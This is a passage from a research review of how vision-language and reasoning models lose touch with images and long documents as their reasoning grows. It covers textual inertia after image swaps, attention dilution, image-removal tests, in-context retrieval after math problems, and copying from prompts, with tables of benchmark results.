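|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14.3% | 78.8% |
| Without a similar amount of other text | 15.8% | 77.1% |
| Without the evidence sentences | 59.5% | 14.6% |

Removing the evidence sentences shifted the log-probability margin between the two answers by 2.07 towards the new one, while removing the final answer shifted it by only 0.07. Neither length nor the final answer seems to be the main cause.

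This still doesn't rule out that the model had settled on an answer earlier, because "evidence sentence" is defined very broadly. It covers any sentence that contains a number, an option letter or one of a long list of words that includes "left", "because" and "answer". Deleting these sentences removes interim conclusions as well as readings of the image. The difference between the rows is also more trustworthy than the absolute figures. Elsewhere in the same study, models that reflected on an intact chain gave the new answer in 59% of cases.

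This failure was somewhat more common in longer reasoning chains. Models kept the old answer in 31% of cases when the chain was in the shortest quarter for that model, and in 46% when it was in the longest quarter. Because the models chose how long to reason, the difference may reflect how much misleading content a chain contains or how hard the question is.

A correction doesn't remove the influence of the old text, either. Fan and colleagues took cases where the model had switched to the new answer, deleted the new observations it had written, and let it continue with the new image still in place. The old answer came back in 69% of cases, compared with 10% when the new observations stayed. In a control without the old reasoning chain, the same deletion produced the old answer 7% of the time. The corrected answers therefore seem to have depended heavily on what the model had written about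 the new image.

### Why this is not reliance on priors

These results are the clearest evidence that textual inertia competes with the image. A prior would favour an answer that is usual in the world, as with the two-eared rabbit, but an angle in a geometry problem is no more likely to be 60° than 50°. The model got the 60° from the first image, so its earlier text was grounded when it wrote it and became wrong only because the researchers changed the image.

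Memorised benchmark answers can't explain the failure. The second image is the published one, so an answer memorised in training would be correct after the swap, which should inflate the models' scores.

The models also repeat mistakes that prior knowledge would not predict. Shi and colleagues looked separately at the 125 questions that Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking got wrong on the first image. After the swap, it was still wrong on 80, and in 72 of those it made the same mistake. The Instruct version repeated its mistake in 48 of 92 such cases.

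In their planted-error test, Zhu and colleagues found a similar tendency when the evidence didn't change. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 100 questions about short videos. The models accepted the false detail or invented support for it in 50% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of error, and explicitly corrected it in at most 7%. In most of the remaining cases, they reached an answer that fitted the video without mentioning the contradiction. What a model says about checking the evidence is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it uses it.

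Errors planted in the first step generally did more damage than errors planted in the third. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the model has correct text to rely on by the third step. If so, inertia can also protect an answer from later errors.

### From the swap to ordinary use

In ordinary use the image stays the same and a model's earlier description of it is often right, so relying on that description can be a reasonable shortcut. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the image halfway through QVQ-72B-Preview's reasoning lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%, while removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The test used MathVista questions that the model couldn't answer from the text alone.

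Sun and colleagues take the small loss as a sign that the model relies too much on its own text. But by the halfway point the model may already have written down everything it needs. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this second explanation. The researchers had models count objects of a given colour and blocked access to the image at different moments. Blocking it lowered accuracy more before the model had written down the relevant colours than afterwards. Supplying a text description also reduced the loss of accuracy, but only if the description included the colours.

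Relying on earlier reasoning is a problem when that reasoning is wrong. Fan and colleagues tested this without changing any images. They collected questions that four Qwen3-VL models had answered wrongly in normal use, then asked each model to check the image again with or without its faulty reasoning chain in the context. The models corrected 21% to 42% of their errors with the chain and 46% to 61% without it. This is the best evidence that textual inertia matters outside the artificial swap. It doesn't show that discarding the chain is better overall, because a fresh attempt could also turn right answers into wrong ones. The errors may also include faulty calculations, not just misreadings of the image.

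Some of this tendency not to revise is unrelated to images. In the text-only math problems studied by Kang and colleagues, over 90% of reflections left the previous answer unchanged, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The size of the drop in VisualSwap therefore doesn't show how often models go wrong in practice. The swap is harder than ordinary use in one way, because it makes a whole chain of reasoning consistently false, while an ordinary misreading may affect a single detail. It is easier in another, because the model can usually read the second image correctly if it looks, while it may misread a small or blurred detail a second time.

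It is also unclear how far the result applies to commercial models, because the test requires writing inside the model's own response, which the providers of closed models don't allow. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Shi and colleagues could run only the version with a user message. The model scored 86.1%, compared with 88.5% when given only the second image. Like the Qwen models, it can use a new image when a user asks it to, but this result doesn't show whether it looks again on its own.

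## Why does attention to the evidence fall as the chain grows, and does it matter?

As a model's reasoning gets longer, the share of its attention that goes to the image usually falls, partly because a fixed total of attention is spread over more tokens. This fall isn't necessarily harmful, because a model that has already written down what it needs from the image may be able to finish without it.

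### How a longer chain dilutes attention

Before a model produces a token, each attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position, called the query, with a similar list for every earlier token, called the key. The comparison gives each earlier token a score:

*s* = (query · key) / √*d*

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

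weight of a token = *e*^*s* / (sum of *e*^*s* over all tokens in the context)

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Look on Demand*, add up these weights over the visual tokens to get the image's attention share. If *V*, *P* and *R* are the sums of *e*^*s* over the visual tokens, the text of the prompt and the reasoning so far, then

image's share = *V* / (*V* + *P* + *R*)

Each new reasoning token adds a positive amount to *R*, while the number of visual tokens stays the same. The image's share of attention therefore falls unless the visual tokens' scores rise relative to those of the text. Zhang and colleagues call this dilution.

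Suppose an image provides 1,000 visual tokens, the prompt has 100 text tokens, and every token gets equal attention weight. The image gets 91% of the attention at the start (1,000 / 1,100), 48% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and 10% after 9,000. To keep its share at 48% after 9,000 tokens, each visual token would need about 8.3 times the weight of a text token. Because weights grow exponentially with attention scores, raising the visual tokens' scores by about 2.1 would be enough. Dilution therefore increases steadily as the chain grows, but a model can offset it when the task requires the image.

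In real models the weights are unequal before any reasoning begins. Zhang and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-8B was about to write the first token of its answer, text tokens scored about 2.5 times as high as visual tokens on average. This puts the image at a disadvantage, though it doesn't mean that text tokens got 2.5 times the weight, because softmax depends on the differences between scores, not their ratios. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap in scores arises because a language model learns its queries and keys mostly from text.

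### How far attention falls

Raghu and Pandev made the most detailed measurements, testing three reasoning models on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. The table compares attention at the first token of the reasoning with attention at the last token of the answer, for the whole image and for the boxed evidence.

| Model | Benchmark | Image's attention share | Drop, whole image | Drop, boxed region |
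|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | MathVista | 9.5% → 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | HallusionBench | 12.5% → 4.4% | 64.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | MMMU-Pro | 8.2% → 1.2% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MathVista | 11.5% → 1.5% | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | HallusionBench | 17.2% → 3.8% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MMMU-Pro | 9.9% → 0.9% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
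| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MathVista | 13.3% → 4.3% | 67.5% | 68.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | HallusionBench | 14.1% → 1.7% | 88.2% | 90.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MMMU-Pro | 9.1% → 1.6% | 82.4% | 78.8% |

Raghu and Pandev give the range for the boxed region as 53% to 91% in their main text, but their detailed results put the lower end at 57%. The boxed region lost nearly the same proportion of its attention as the whole image, as would happen if dilution affected all visual tokens alike. In the two Qwen models, the boxed region even took a slightly larger share of the attention that remained on the image. These figures don't support Raghu and Pandev's description of the decline as "evidence-specific", meaning that the models disengage from the parts of the image that matter.

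Other studies find a similar decline. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tracked attention in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell, while attention to the model's own text rose. The decline also appeared when they took only the highest attention value across all heads and layers, so it isn't just the result of averaging in heads that rarely attend to the image. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) describes the same shift from image to reasoning in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking.

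Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. On 300 photographs, Fang and colleagues found that MM-Eureka and R1-OneVision gave less attention to visual tokens, and more to text, than the Qwen2.5-VL model they are based on. Reasoning models write more, so dilution might account for the difference.

Dilution can't fully explain what Liu and colleagues found in a reasoning model, the kind that had lost accuracy on their perception benchmarks. It gave less attention to the image and more to the user's instruction than a non-reasoning model did. When the researchers steered it into writing a longer chain, attention to the image fell further and attention to the instruction rose further. Like the image, the instruction doesn't grow with the chain, so dilution should have reduced its share too. Something must therefore have changed the attention scores themselves. Reasoning training may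 explain the difference between the two models. The steering may explain the shift in the longer chain, because it alters the internal states from which the model computes its queries and keys.

### When low attention goes with wrong answers

A decline in attention would matter more if it predicted errors. To test this, Raghu and Pandev gave each chain a single score for its attention to the image across the reasoning. Longer chains had lower scores (a correlation of −0.43), as expected from dilution, so the score might only have been a proxy for length.

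They checked by using both the attention score and the length to predict whether answers were correct. They fitted the prediction on one benchmark and tested it on another, which gave 18 combinations of model and benchmarks. They then shuffled each measure in turn to see which shuffle made the predictions worse. Attention mattered more than length in 10 of the 18 combinations, only slightly more than half. In 148 of 180 separate fits, more attention to the image went with a better chance of a correct answer at a given length, so the attention score contains some information that length doesn't.

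The relationship between attention to the image and correctness also varied between benchmarks. On HallusionBench, wrong answers came with less attention to the image throughout the reasoning. On MathVista, attention to the image started higher in chains that ended in wrong answers than in those that ended in correct ones, but was generally lower later.

Raghu and Pandev were most concerned about answers that are confident but have little visual attention behind them. They measured confidence by entropy, which is low when the model's next-token probabilities favour one option and high when they are spread over many. Their statistical model has a term for the combination of the two:

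log-odds of a correct answer = *β*₀ + *β*₁*E* + *β*₂*V* + *β*₃*EV* + *β*₄*L*

*E* is the entropy, *V* is now the attention score and *L* is the length, each measured relative to its average. For a confident answer with little visual attention, *E* and *V* are both negative, so their product is positive. A negative *β*₃ therefore means the combination is riskier than the separate terms imply.

On MMMU-Pro, *β*₃ was −0.41 for GLM-4.6V-Flash and −0.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, both statistically significant. On MathVista it was close to zero or slightly positive. Raghu and Pandev argue that MMMU-Pro requires a model to keep looking at the image, whereas in MathVista it can turn the diagram into symbols early and then work with those. This is plausible, but they compared whole benchmarks and did not measure how much each question depended on continued attention to the image. In the simplest version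 of their analysis, a third of GLM's confident MMMU-Pro answers with little visual attention were wrong, compared with 6% of its other confident answers, but the first group contained only about six answers per test.

They then tried using visual attention to filter out errors. Their baseline accepts the 90% of answers with the lowest entropy. The visual check rejects the 5% of accepted answers with the least attention to the image, then relaxes the entropy limit until 90% of all answers are accepted again. For GLM on MMMU-Pro, this lowered the error rate among accepted answers by 1.9 percentage points. On MathVista, it raised GLM's error rate by almost as much. The check helped in 6 of the 18 combinations and hurt in 12, so it is useful only if you already know that the task needs sustained attention to the image.

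### Attention is an imperfect sign of influence

These results are correlations, and attention may fall harmlessly once a model has moved on from reading the image to calculating with what it has written. The weights may also fail to show which parts of the image influence the text. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, tested this in four reasoning models. They divided each image into regions, blocked attention to some of them, and measured how much less probable the model's own text became:

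influence of a region = log-probability of the text with the region visible − log-probability with it blocked

They then compared the ranking of the regions by influence with their ranking by average attention. The correlation was about 0.40, only a little higher than the 0.30 they got from random scores. When they learned a separate importance for each attention head, the correlation rose to about 0.70. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but a plain average over heads and layers loses much of it.

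Kang and colleagues used this better estimate to track which regions mattered at each step of the reasoning. The pattern of influence was steadier in 1,500 successful chains than in 1,500 unsuccessful ones, where the model kept switching between regions. Plotted as a point that moves with each step, the pattern traced a path about half as long in the successful chains (0.003 against 0.006, in the study's units) and much less winding.

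The researchers found a different pattern when models hallucinated objects in POPE, a set of yes/no questions about what is in a photograph. Influence stayed concentrated on one wrong object throughout the reasoning. These errors don't come from too little attention to the image, so increasing it might not prevent them.

It is also unclear whether switching between image regions causes wrong answers, since a confusing image could lead to both. The estimates may be less reliable for incorrect chains, because the researchers trained their estimator on correctly answered questions. Its accuracy dropped about a fifth of the way through incorrect chains, so some of the apparent switching could be estimation error.

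### What happens when attention goes up

Experiments that change attention directly avoid some of these problems. Shi and colleagues did this in VisualSwap, where the image changes after the model has finished its first chain of reasoning. While the model wrote its continuation, they doubled the attention weights on all image tokens in every layer and head. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the Instruct version.

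This is good evidence that too little weight on the image causes part of the failure. But doubling the weights restored slightly less than half of the accuracy the reasoning model had lost to the swap, and about a third of what the Instruct model had lost. The swap also favours this remedy, because in ordinary use the earlier text is often right and moving weight away from it could do harm.

Shi and colleagues also use attention to explain why a user's request to look again works much better than the model's own statement that it will. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the attention score for the image rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's statement, and from 0.65 to 2.85 after a user's request. The increase was twice as large after the request, but the final score was only 18% higher. In another of the four layers they report, the final scores were practically the same (1.20 and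 1.21). The large gap in accuracy between the two cases therefore probably depends on how the model uses the visual information as well as on how much it attends to the image.

Another way to raise attention is to show the image again. *More Thinking, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that inserting the image at regular intervals sharply raised attention to it and improved reasoning, as did inserting reminders such as "I have to look back". Repeating the image directly counteracts dilution. In the worked example, a second copy after 9,000 tokens of reasoning would raise the image's share from 10% to 18%. The improvement shows that access to the image still had some value late in the chain, but it doesn't establish the paper's stronger conclusion that "visual forgetting" is the fundamental reason why reasoning falls short in tasks with images.

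### What happens when the image disappears

If falling attention is harmless because the model has already taken what it needs, removing the image partway through should cost little. Sammani and Deligiannis tested this by deleting all visual tokens after the model had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens. These are the average accuracies of their eight models:

| Benchmark | Image kept | Deleted after 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
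|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 45.6% | 33.4% | 39.2% | 44.0% | 44.9% |
| WeMath | 67.9% | 61.2% | 65.3% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| MMStar | 65.5% | 62.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| HallusionBench | 71.5% | 70.7% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that models depend on the image mainly early on and need it much less after about 200 tokens. The early losses on LogicVista and WeMath, which require several steps of logic or mathematics, fit this account.

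However, the recovery at later points occurs partly because many responses ended before the image was due to be deleted. The prompts had asked the models to describe their thinking briefly. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote only 109 tokens on average, so deleting the image after 200 tokens would usually have changed nothing.

Deletion is a fairer test when many chains are still running. This was the case for Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, where deletion after 200 tokens removed nearly as much of the prompt, averaged over all questions, as deletion after 50. Deletion after 200 tokens lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 46.0%, and deletion after 300 lowered it to 47.5%. The model was evidently still using the image to some extent several hundred tokens into its reasoning.

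Deleting the visual tokens also doesn't remove everything the model has learned from them. For each token it reads, a model stores the key and another list of numbers, the value, which carries the information that attention passes on. Sammani and Deligiannis kept the stored keys and values for the text. The model had computed these while the image was available, so they may contain visual information that the words do not express.

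The image-removal experiment by Sun and colleagues was stricter because they also cleared the stored entries and had the model continue from the text of its reasoning alone. The small loss they found at the halfway point suggests that by then, that text contained most of what the model was going to use.

Two other experiments separate what a model has written from how long it has been writing. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026) paired images that contained two facts with conversation histories that stated only one of them, then asked about both. Once the text had stated a fact, the model could recover it without the image, and access to the image helped less than before for 79 of the 80 images. *Do VLMs Need to Keep Looking at Long Videos?* (2026) reports that rereading a video adds little after a model has written down the evidence it needs, but that the text replaces the video only for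 the facts it states. When a model can safely stop looking therefore depends on how complete and correct its notes are, which a token count doesn't measure.

A model's notes may contain everything it needs for one question but not what it needs for the next. In *Keep the Reasoning, Read the Image*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a method that saves memory by discarding stored entries as the reasoning grows. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking a reasoning question about a chart, then a simple descriptive question about the same chart. By then, the method had discarded 97.9% of the image's entries. Accuracy on the descriptive question was 24.3 points lower than with the full memory, compared with 8.3 points lower when that question came first. Protecting a small reserve of image entries recovered 17.7 of the 24.3 points. With the full memory, the model answered 85.7% of the follow-up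 questions correctly, so a long round of reasoning had not stopped it from reading the chart to answer a new question.

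## Can a model still retrieve a fact from a long text after reasoning?

A model returning to a chart has a single image to search, but a long document can contain thousands of facts. The model may have to reason for a while before it can identify the relevant one. It then has to find that fact in its context and reproduce it exactly, which is called in-context retrieval.

Retrieval from long texts can fail even without much reasoning. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) warns that a model that accepts a long input may not use it well. Some earlier models failed "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide one statement in a long text and ask for it. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025)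 cites earlier findings that models retrieve facts less well from the middle of an input than from either end.

The best models have improved quickly. In OpenAI's MRCR, a demanding test, a model must reproduce one specific reply from a very long conversation that contains several replies to the same request. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores on the eight-reply version with inputs of up to a million tokens: 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a lasting problem with long inputs.

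However, an MRCR question specifies which reply to find, so the model doesn't have to work that out first. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort level, so these scores don't show whether reasoning helped or hurt.

### Retrieval after a math problem

*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) tests retrieval when the model has to reason first. Each prompt contains a dictionary of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens that pairs numbers (the keys) with random ten-character strings (the values). In the direct version, the prompt gives a key and asks for its value. In the other version, the model must solve a math problem to find the key. For example, it might find that *x* = 2880 and then have to copy the value listed under 2880.

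Because the values are random, a model can't guess them from what it learned in training. A correct answer must come from the dictionary, so accuracy is a good measure of grounding here.

The researchers tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three are versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the ordinary Instruct model, one trained on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 (R1-Distill), and one trained further on very long texts (ProLong). Each cell below shows two average accuracies, the first for dictionaries of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and the second for dictionaries of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.

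| Model | Direct question | After a math problem | After math, with the start of the entry supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6% / 25.5% | 27.1% / 2.2% | 40.7% / 7.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% / 15.8% | 32.0% / 2.0% | 32.8% / 5.7% |
| ProLong-8B-512K | 79.5% / 30.3% | 7.7% / 0.0% | 22.2% / 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.1% / 33.8% | 33.0% / 11.9% | 37.7% / 16.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% / 43.2% | 47.6% / 8.8% | 53.2% / 16.2% |
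| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% / 37.0% | 53.4% / 14.9% | 52.5% / 17.9% |

Every model was much worse at retrieving the fact after working on a math problem, even though its accuracy on the math stayed high. Whitecross and Rahimi call this being "lost in thought".

The last column comes from a follow-up experiment called the injection test. For each model and dictionary length, the researchers took 200 chains in which the model had solved the math correctly. They cut off each chain at the point where the model began to look up the value, then inserted a short passage that restated the correct key and gave the start of its entry, copied exactly from the dictionary, such as "2880,". The model only had to continue with the value.

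With this help, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct copied the value correctly 40.7% of the time with the shorter dictionaries, compared with 80.6% when asked directly. Losing track of the key, or not knowing how the entry begins, therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of its drop in accuracy. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, the help made almost no difference.

Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the models mostly identify what to retrieve but fail to copy it faithfully. But the test doesn't quite separate copying from finding, because a model that has just read "2880," still has to locate the same characters among hundreds or thousands of similar entries. In the example they print, Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong ten-character value with and without the inserted passage. A model making up characters would be unlikely to produce the same string twice, so Qwen3-8B may have been reading the value from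 the wrong entry.

### Do the reasoning tokens get in the way?

Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the reasoning itself acts as a distractor, because a solution full of numbers resembles a list of keys. They didn't test this directly, but their other measurements bear on it. These are the results for the shorter dictionaries:

| Model | Share of direct accuracy lost after math | Chains with correct math that attempt the lookup | Extra tokens compared with the direct question |
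|---|---|---|---|
| ProLong-8B-512K | 90.3% | 65.9% | +91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.3% | 95.8% | +1,264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.9% | 97.0% | +828 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.7% | 41.0% | −1,973 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 42.2% | 97.0% | +236 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 26.8% | 99.6% | +393 |

The amount of extra text can't explain the pattern. ProLong lost nearly all its accuracy after writing only 91 more tokens, when the prompt was already at least 4,000 tokens long. R1-Distill wrote almost 2,000 more tokens for the direct question than for the math version, so it must have reasoned at length about the direct question, and it still did better on it. A few tokens could distract a model if they look enough like keys, but then the content of the reasoning would matter more than its length.

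The best evidence that reasoning interferes with retrieval comes from Qwen3-8B. Turning on thinking lowered its accuracy on direct questions, which require no calculation, from 82.2% to 72.9%. But it raised accuracy after a math problem from 47.6% to 53.4%. R1-Distill likewise does worse than the ordinary Llama model on direct questions and slightly better after math. Better math may explain part of the gains after math problems, but reasoning clearly doesn't always make retrieval worse.

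Some models may fail because they don't try to look up the value. R1-Distill tried in only 41% of the chains where it had solved the math. If all its correct answers came from those chains, roughly four in five attempts succeeded, a higher rate than on direct questions. This estimate is rough because another model, Gemma 3, identified the attempts and may have missed some. The other models usually did try. ProLong tried in two thirds of the chains where it had solved the math, but scored only 7.7% overall.

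Another possibility is that models struggle to switch from algebra to looking something up. This would fit ProLong's collapse after so few extra tokens. The inserted passage is written as if the model were saying that it is looking back at the table, so it makes the switch for the model. It recovered about 14 points each for ProLong and Llama, but most of their loss remained. In VisualSwap, a user's request to check again worked far better than a statement in the model's own text that it would do so. Whitecross and Rahimi don't report the equivalent test, in which the model would finish the math and the user would then ask for the key in a new message.

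The two versions of the task also differ before the model writes anything. When the question comes before the dictionary, the direct version gives the model the key before it reads the entries, whereas in the math version it has to read the whole dictionary before it can work out the key. The researchers varied whether the question came before or after the dictionary, but their averages combine the two. In the examples they print, the keys are closer together in the math version (2880 and 2887, for instance) than in the direct version. If that is true of the whole test, the math version's entries would be easier to confuse.

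A better control would give the model the key outright but make it solve an unrelated math problem before answering. If accuracy still fell, the reasoning would be the cause. The experiment shows that small models are bad at retrieving a fact they have to identify for themselves, but it doesn't yet show that the reasoning tokens cause the failure.

### Many lookups in one chain

Some tasks require a model to consult its input hundreds of times as it reasons. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has models work through algorithms by hand for problems from the programming site LeetCode. The inputs are fairly short, with a median of 2,702 tokens at the hardest level, but the researchers estimate that solving one of these hardest problems without guessing takes about a million tokens of reasoning. GPT-5 answered 84.2% of the easiest problems correctly and 27.8% of the hardest. Claude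 Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 17.6%.

To see where the errors come from, Ding and colleagues studied a simple task called Two Sum, in which the model gets a list of numbers and has to find two that add up to a target. The usual method is to go through the list, calculate the partner each number needs, and check whether that partner has already appeared. The reasoning model QwQ got 98% of its equations right, but its accuracy on the task fell as the list grew and reached zero at 1,000 numbers.

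With shorter lists, QwQ mostly found the right pair but gave the wrong positions, for example because it had skipped a number. With longer lists, it more often failed to find the pair. In one case, the target was 1,973 and the model had reached −29,780. It correctly worked out that it needed 31,753, then wrote that this number was not present. The number was in the prompt, and the model had written it down 226 positions earlier. Textual inertia doesn't explain this error, because the model's text agreed with the evidence.

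These results don't separate the effects of long reasoning from those of long input, since a longer list increases both. QwQ may also have failed completely at 1,000 numbers partly because it had too little space. It could write at most about 32,000 tokens, or 32 for each number.

Ding and colleagues also used GPT-5 to review QwQ's wrong answers across the benchmark, and it found retrieval failures in 71.1% of them. This figure includes cases where QwQ forgot its own earlier conclusions as well as cases where it misread the input. Without a comparable figure for correct answers, it's hard to say how often these failures caused the wrong answers. GPT-5 also found that QwQ failed to explore alternatives properly in 89.2% of the wrong answers.

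Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high still improved its accuracy at all three difficulty levels, with the largest gain, 5.8 points, on the hardest problems. If the extra reasoning caused more retrieval errors, its benefits outweighed them.

Reasoning can also improve retrieval. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models count how many times a certain kind of item appears in a passage. With passages of 20,000 tokens, turning thinking on raised one model's accuracy from 13.3% to 73.3% and another's from 3.3% to 33.3%. Reasoning lets a model find the items one by one and keep a running count, instead of having to gather them all at once to answer immediately. Accuracy with thinking on still fell as the passages got longer, because each step depends on another successful retrieval.

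### When the model can find the facts but still fails

Good retrieval doesn't guarantee a good answer. Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, gave ten models nested arithmetic problems, then hid the same problems in stories of about 10,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every bare problem but only 55.3% of those in stories. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell from 98.4% to 41.2%, and its ordinary model V3 fell further, from 93.7% to 25.1%. Length may not be the only cause, because the stories also express the arithmetic in everyday language and add related but irrelevant detail.

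To isolate the effect of length, Du and colleagues took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays between the information and the question. They tested retrieval separately by asking the models to recite the information and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did this for 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems at the greatest length, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

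Replacing the essays with blank space reduced the harm but didn't remove it. The researchers then masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama and another small model, Mistral-7B, still lost between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task. Dilution can't explain this loss, because the models spread their attention over the same tokens as in the short version, and only the distance between the information and the question had changed. Distance doesn't explain all of the harm either, because accuracy also fell when blank space came before the information and the question followed it directly.

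Du and colleagues showed that a model could recite the facts when asked, but not that it retrieved them correctly while solving the problem, so "perfect retrieval" is a slightly misleading description of this setup. The larger commercial models of the time also did much better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school math and 1 point on general knowledge, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the same math problems.

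Du and colleagues suggest that their results fit with findings that very long reasoning chains can hurt performance. This is possible, since reasoning also makes the context longer, but they only tested longer inputs. A long input may also make a model reason less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 8,003 tokens of reasoning on a set of math problems, but only 3,762 when the same problems came with a long input. A reasoning model that does worse on a long document may therefore have reasoned too little rather than too much.

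Copying out the relevant facts can help. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the information it needed, then solve the problem from a new prompt containing only the recitation and the question. This raised its accuracy on math problems from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays.

### Reasoning that copies the document

Models also copy from the prompt without being told to, and they don't always pick the relevant parts. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured this in seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models solved arithmetic word problems that need 10 to 20 steps, with the relevant statements scattered among irrelevant ones in prompts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The researchers measured copying by checking every sequence of *n* consecutive tokens in the reasoning chain:

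overlap rate = sequences that also appear in the prompt / all sequences in the chain

All seven models copied more as the prompts grew. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overlap rate for three-token sequences, which rose from 20.0% to 29.7%, while the rate for Qwen-3.5-Plus rose from 41.5% to 70.8%. Part of this increase could be coincidence, because a longer prompt contains more short sequences for the reasoning to match. Ten-token sequences are better evidence of copying, and with a 64,000-token prompt, more than half of those in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning came from the prompt.

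Chains that copied the most were usually wrong. Fang and colleagues break down their results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the longest prompts by difficulty, and adding up the groups gives these totals for ten-token sequences:

| Overlap rate | Number of chains | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 208 | 55% |
| 20% to 40% | 721 | 64% |
| 40% to 60% | 105 | 11% |
| 60% or more | 16 | 0% |

Chains with a moderate amount of copying were more accurate than those with little, and this held at six of the seven difficulty levels. Accuracy collapsed only when copying exceeded 40%. About one chain in nine passed that level, and those chains accounted for roughly a quarter of the wrong answers.

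Even this collapse doesn't prove that copying causes errors, since a model may start copying only after it has failed to work out which statements matter. Fang and colleagues rule out one simple alternative by comparing problems with the same number of steps, but such problems can still differ in how confusing their irrelevant statements are. Comparing several reasoning chains for the same problem would be a better control. A training method that penalizes copying irrelevant text improved accuracy, which supports a causal role for copying, although training can change other behavior too.

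Heavy copying can also lower scores by using up the available tokens. DeepSeek's chains averaged about 21,000 tokens when the overlap rate was below 40% and more than 58,000 at the highest rates. In two of the Qwen models, most high-overlap chains ran out of tokens. In one example from a different test, a model asked to find the three most common words in a long list copied the list until it reached its 16,384-token limit and never gave an answer. Claude Opus 4.5's chains didn't get longer with more copying, but its accuracy still fell.

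Which text a model copies seems to matter more than how much it copies. Fang and colleagues know which statements each problem depends on, so they could measure copying from relevant and irrelevant text separately. DeepSeek copied more of the relevant text and less of the irrelevant text in its correct chains than in its incorrect ones. In five of the six other models, the balance also shifted toward relevant text in correct chains. The exception was again Claude Opus 4.5, which copied too little for the comparison to be very informative.

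These results cast some doubt on the idea that models stop consulting the text as they reason. A model that copies long passages word for word is still using the prompt, but it isn't selecting the parts it needs. Here the evidence competes with irrelevant material in the prompt, not with prior knowledge. The same may be true in Whitecross and Rahimi's example, where Qwen3-8B listed more than 250 keys before giving the wrong dictionary value. They describe the model as listing the keys "from memory", but the list starts and ends with the same keys as the dictionary in the prompt.

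## Does turning on reasoning make answers less faithful to documents?

Lists of random strings are a deliberately artificial test. More often, people give a model a document and ask for a summary, notes or the answer to a question. On these tasks, reasoning tends to help when the model has to combine facts from several places. It helps less, and sometimes does harm, when the model only has to report what the text states.

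### Summaries with more and less reasoning

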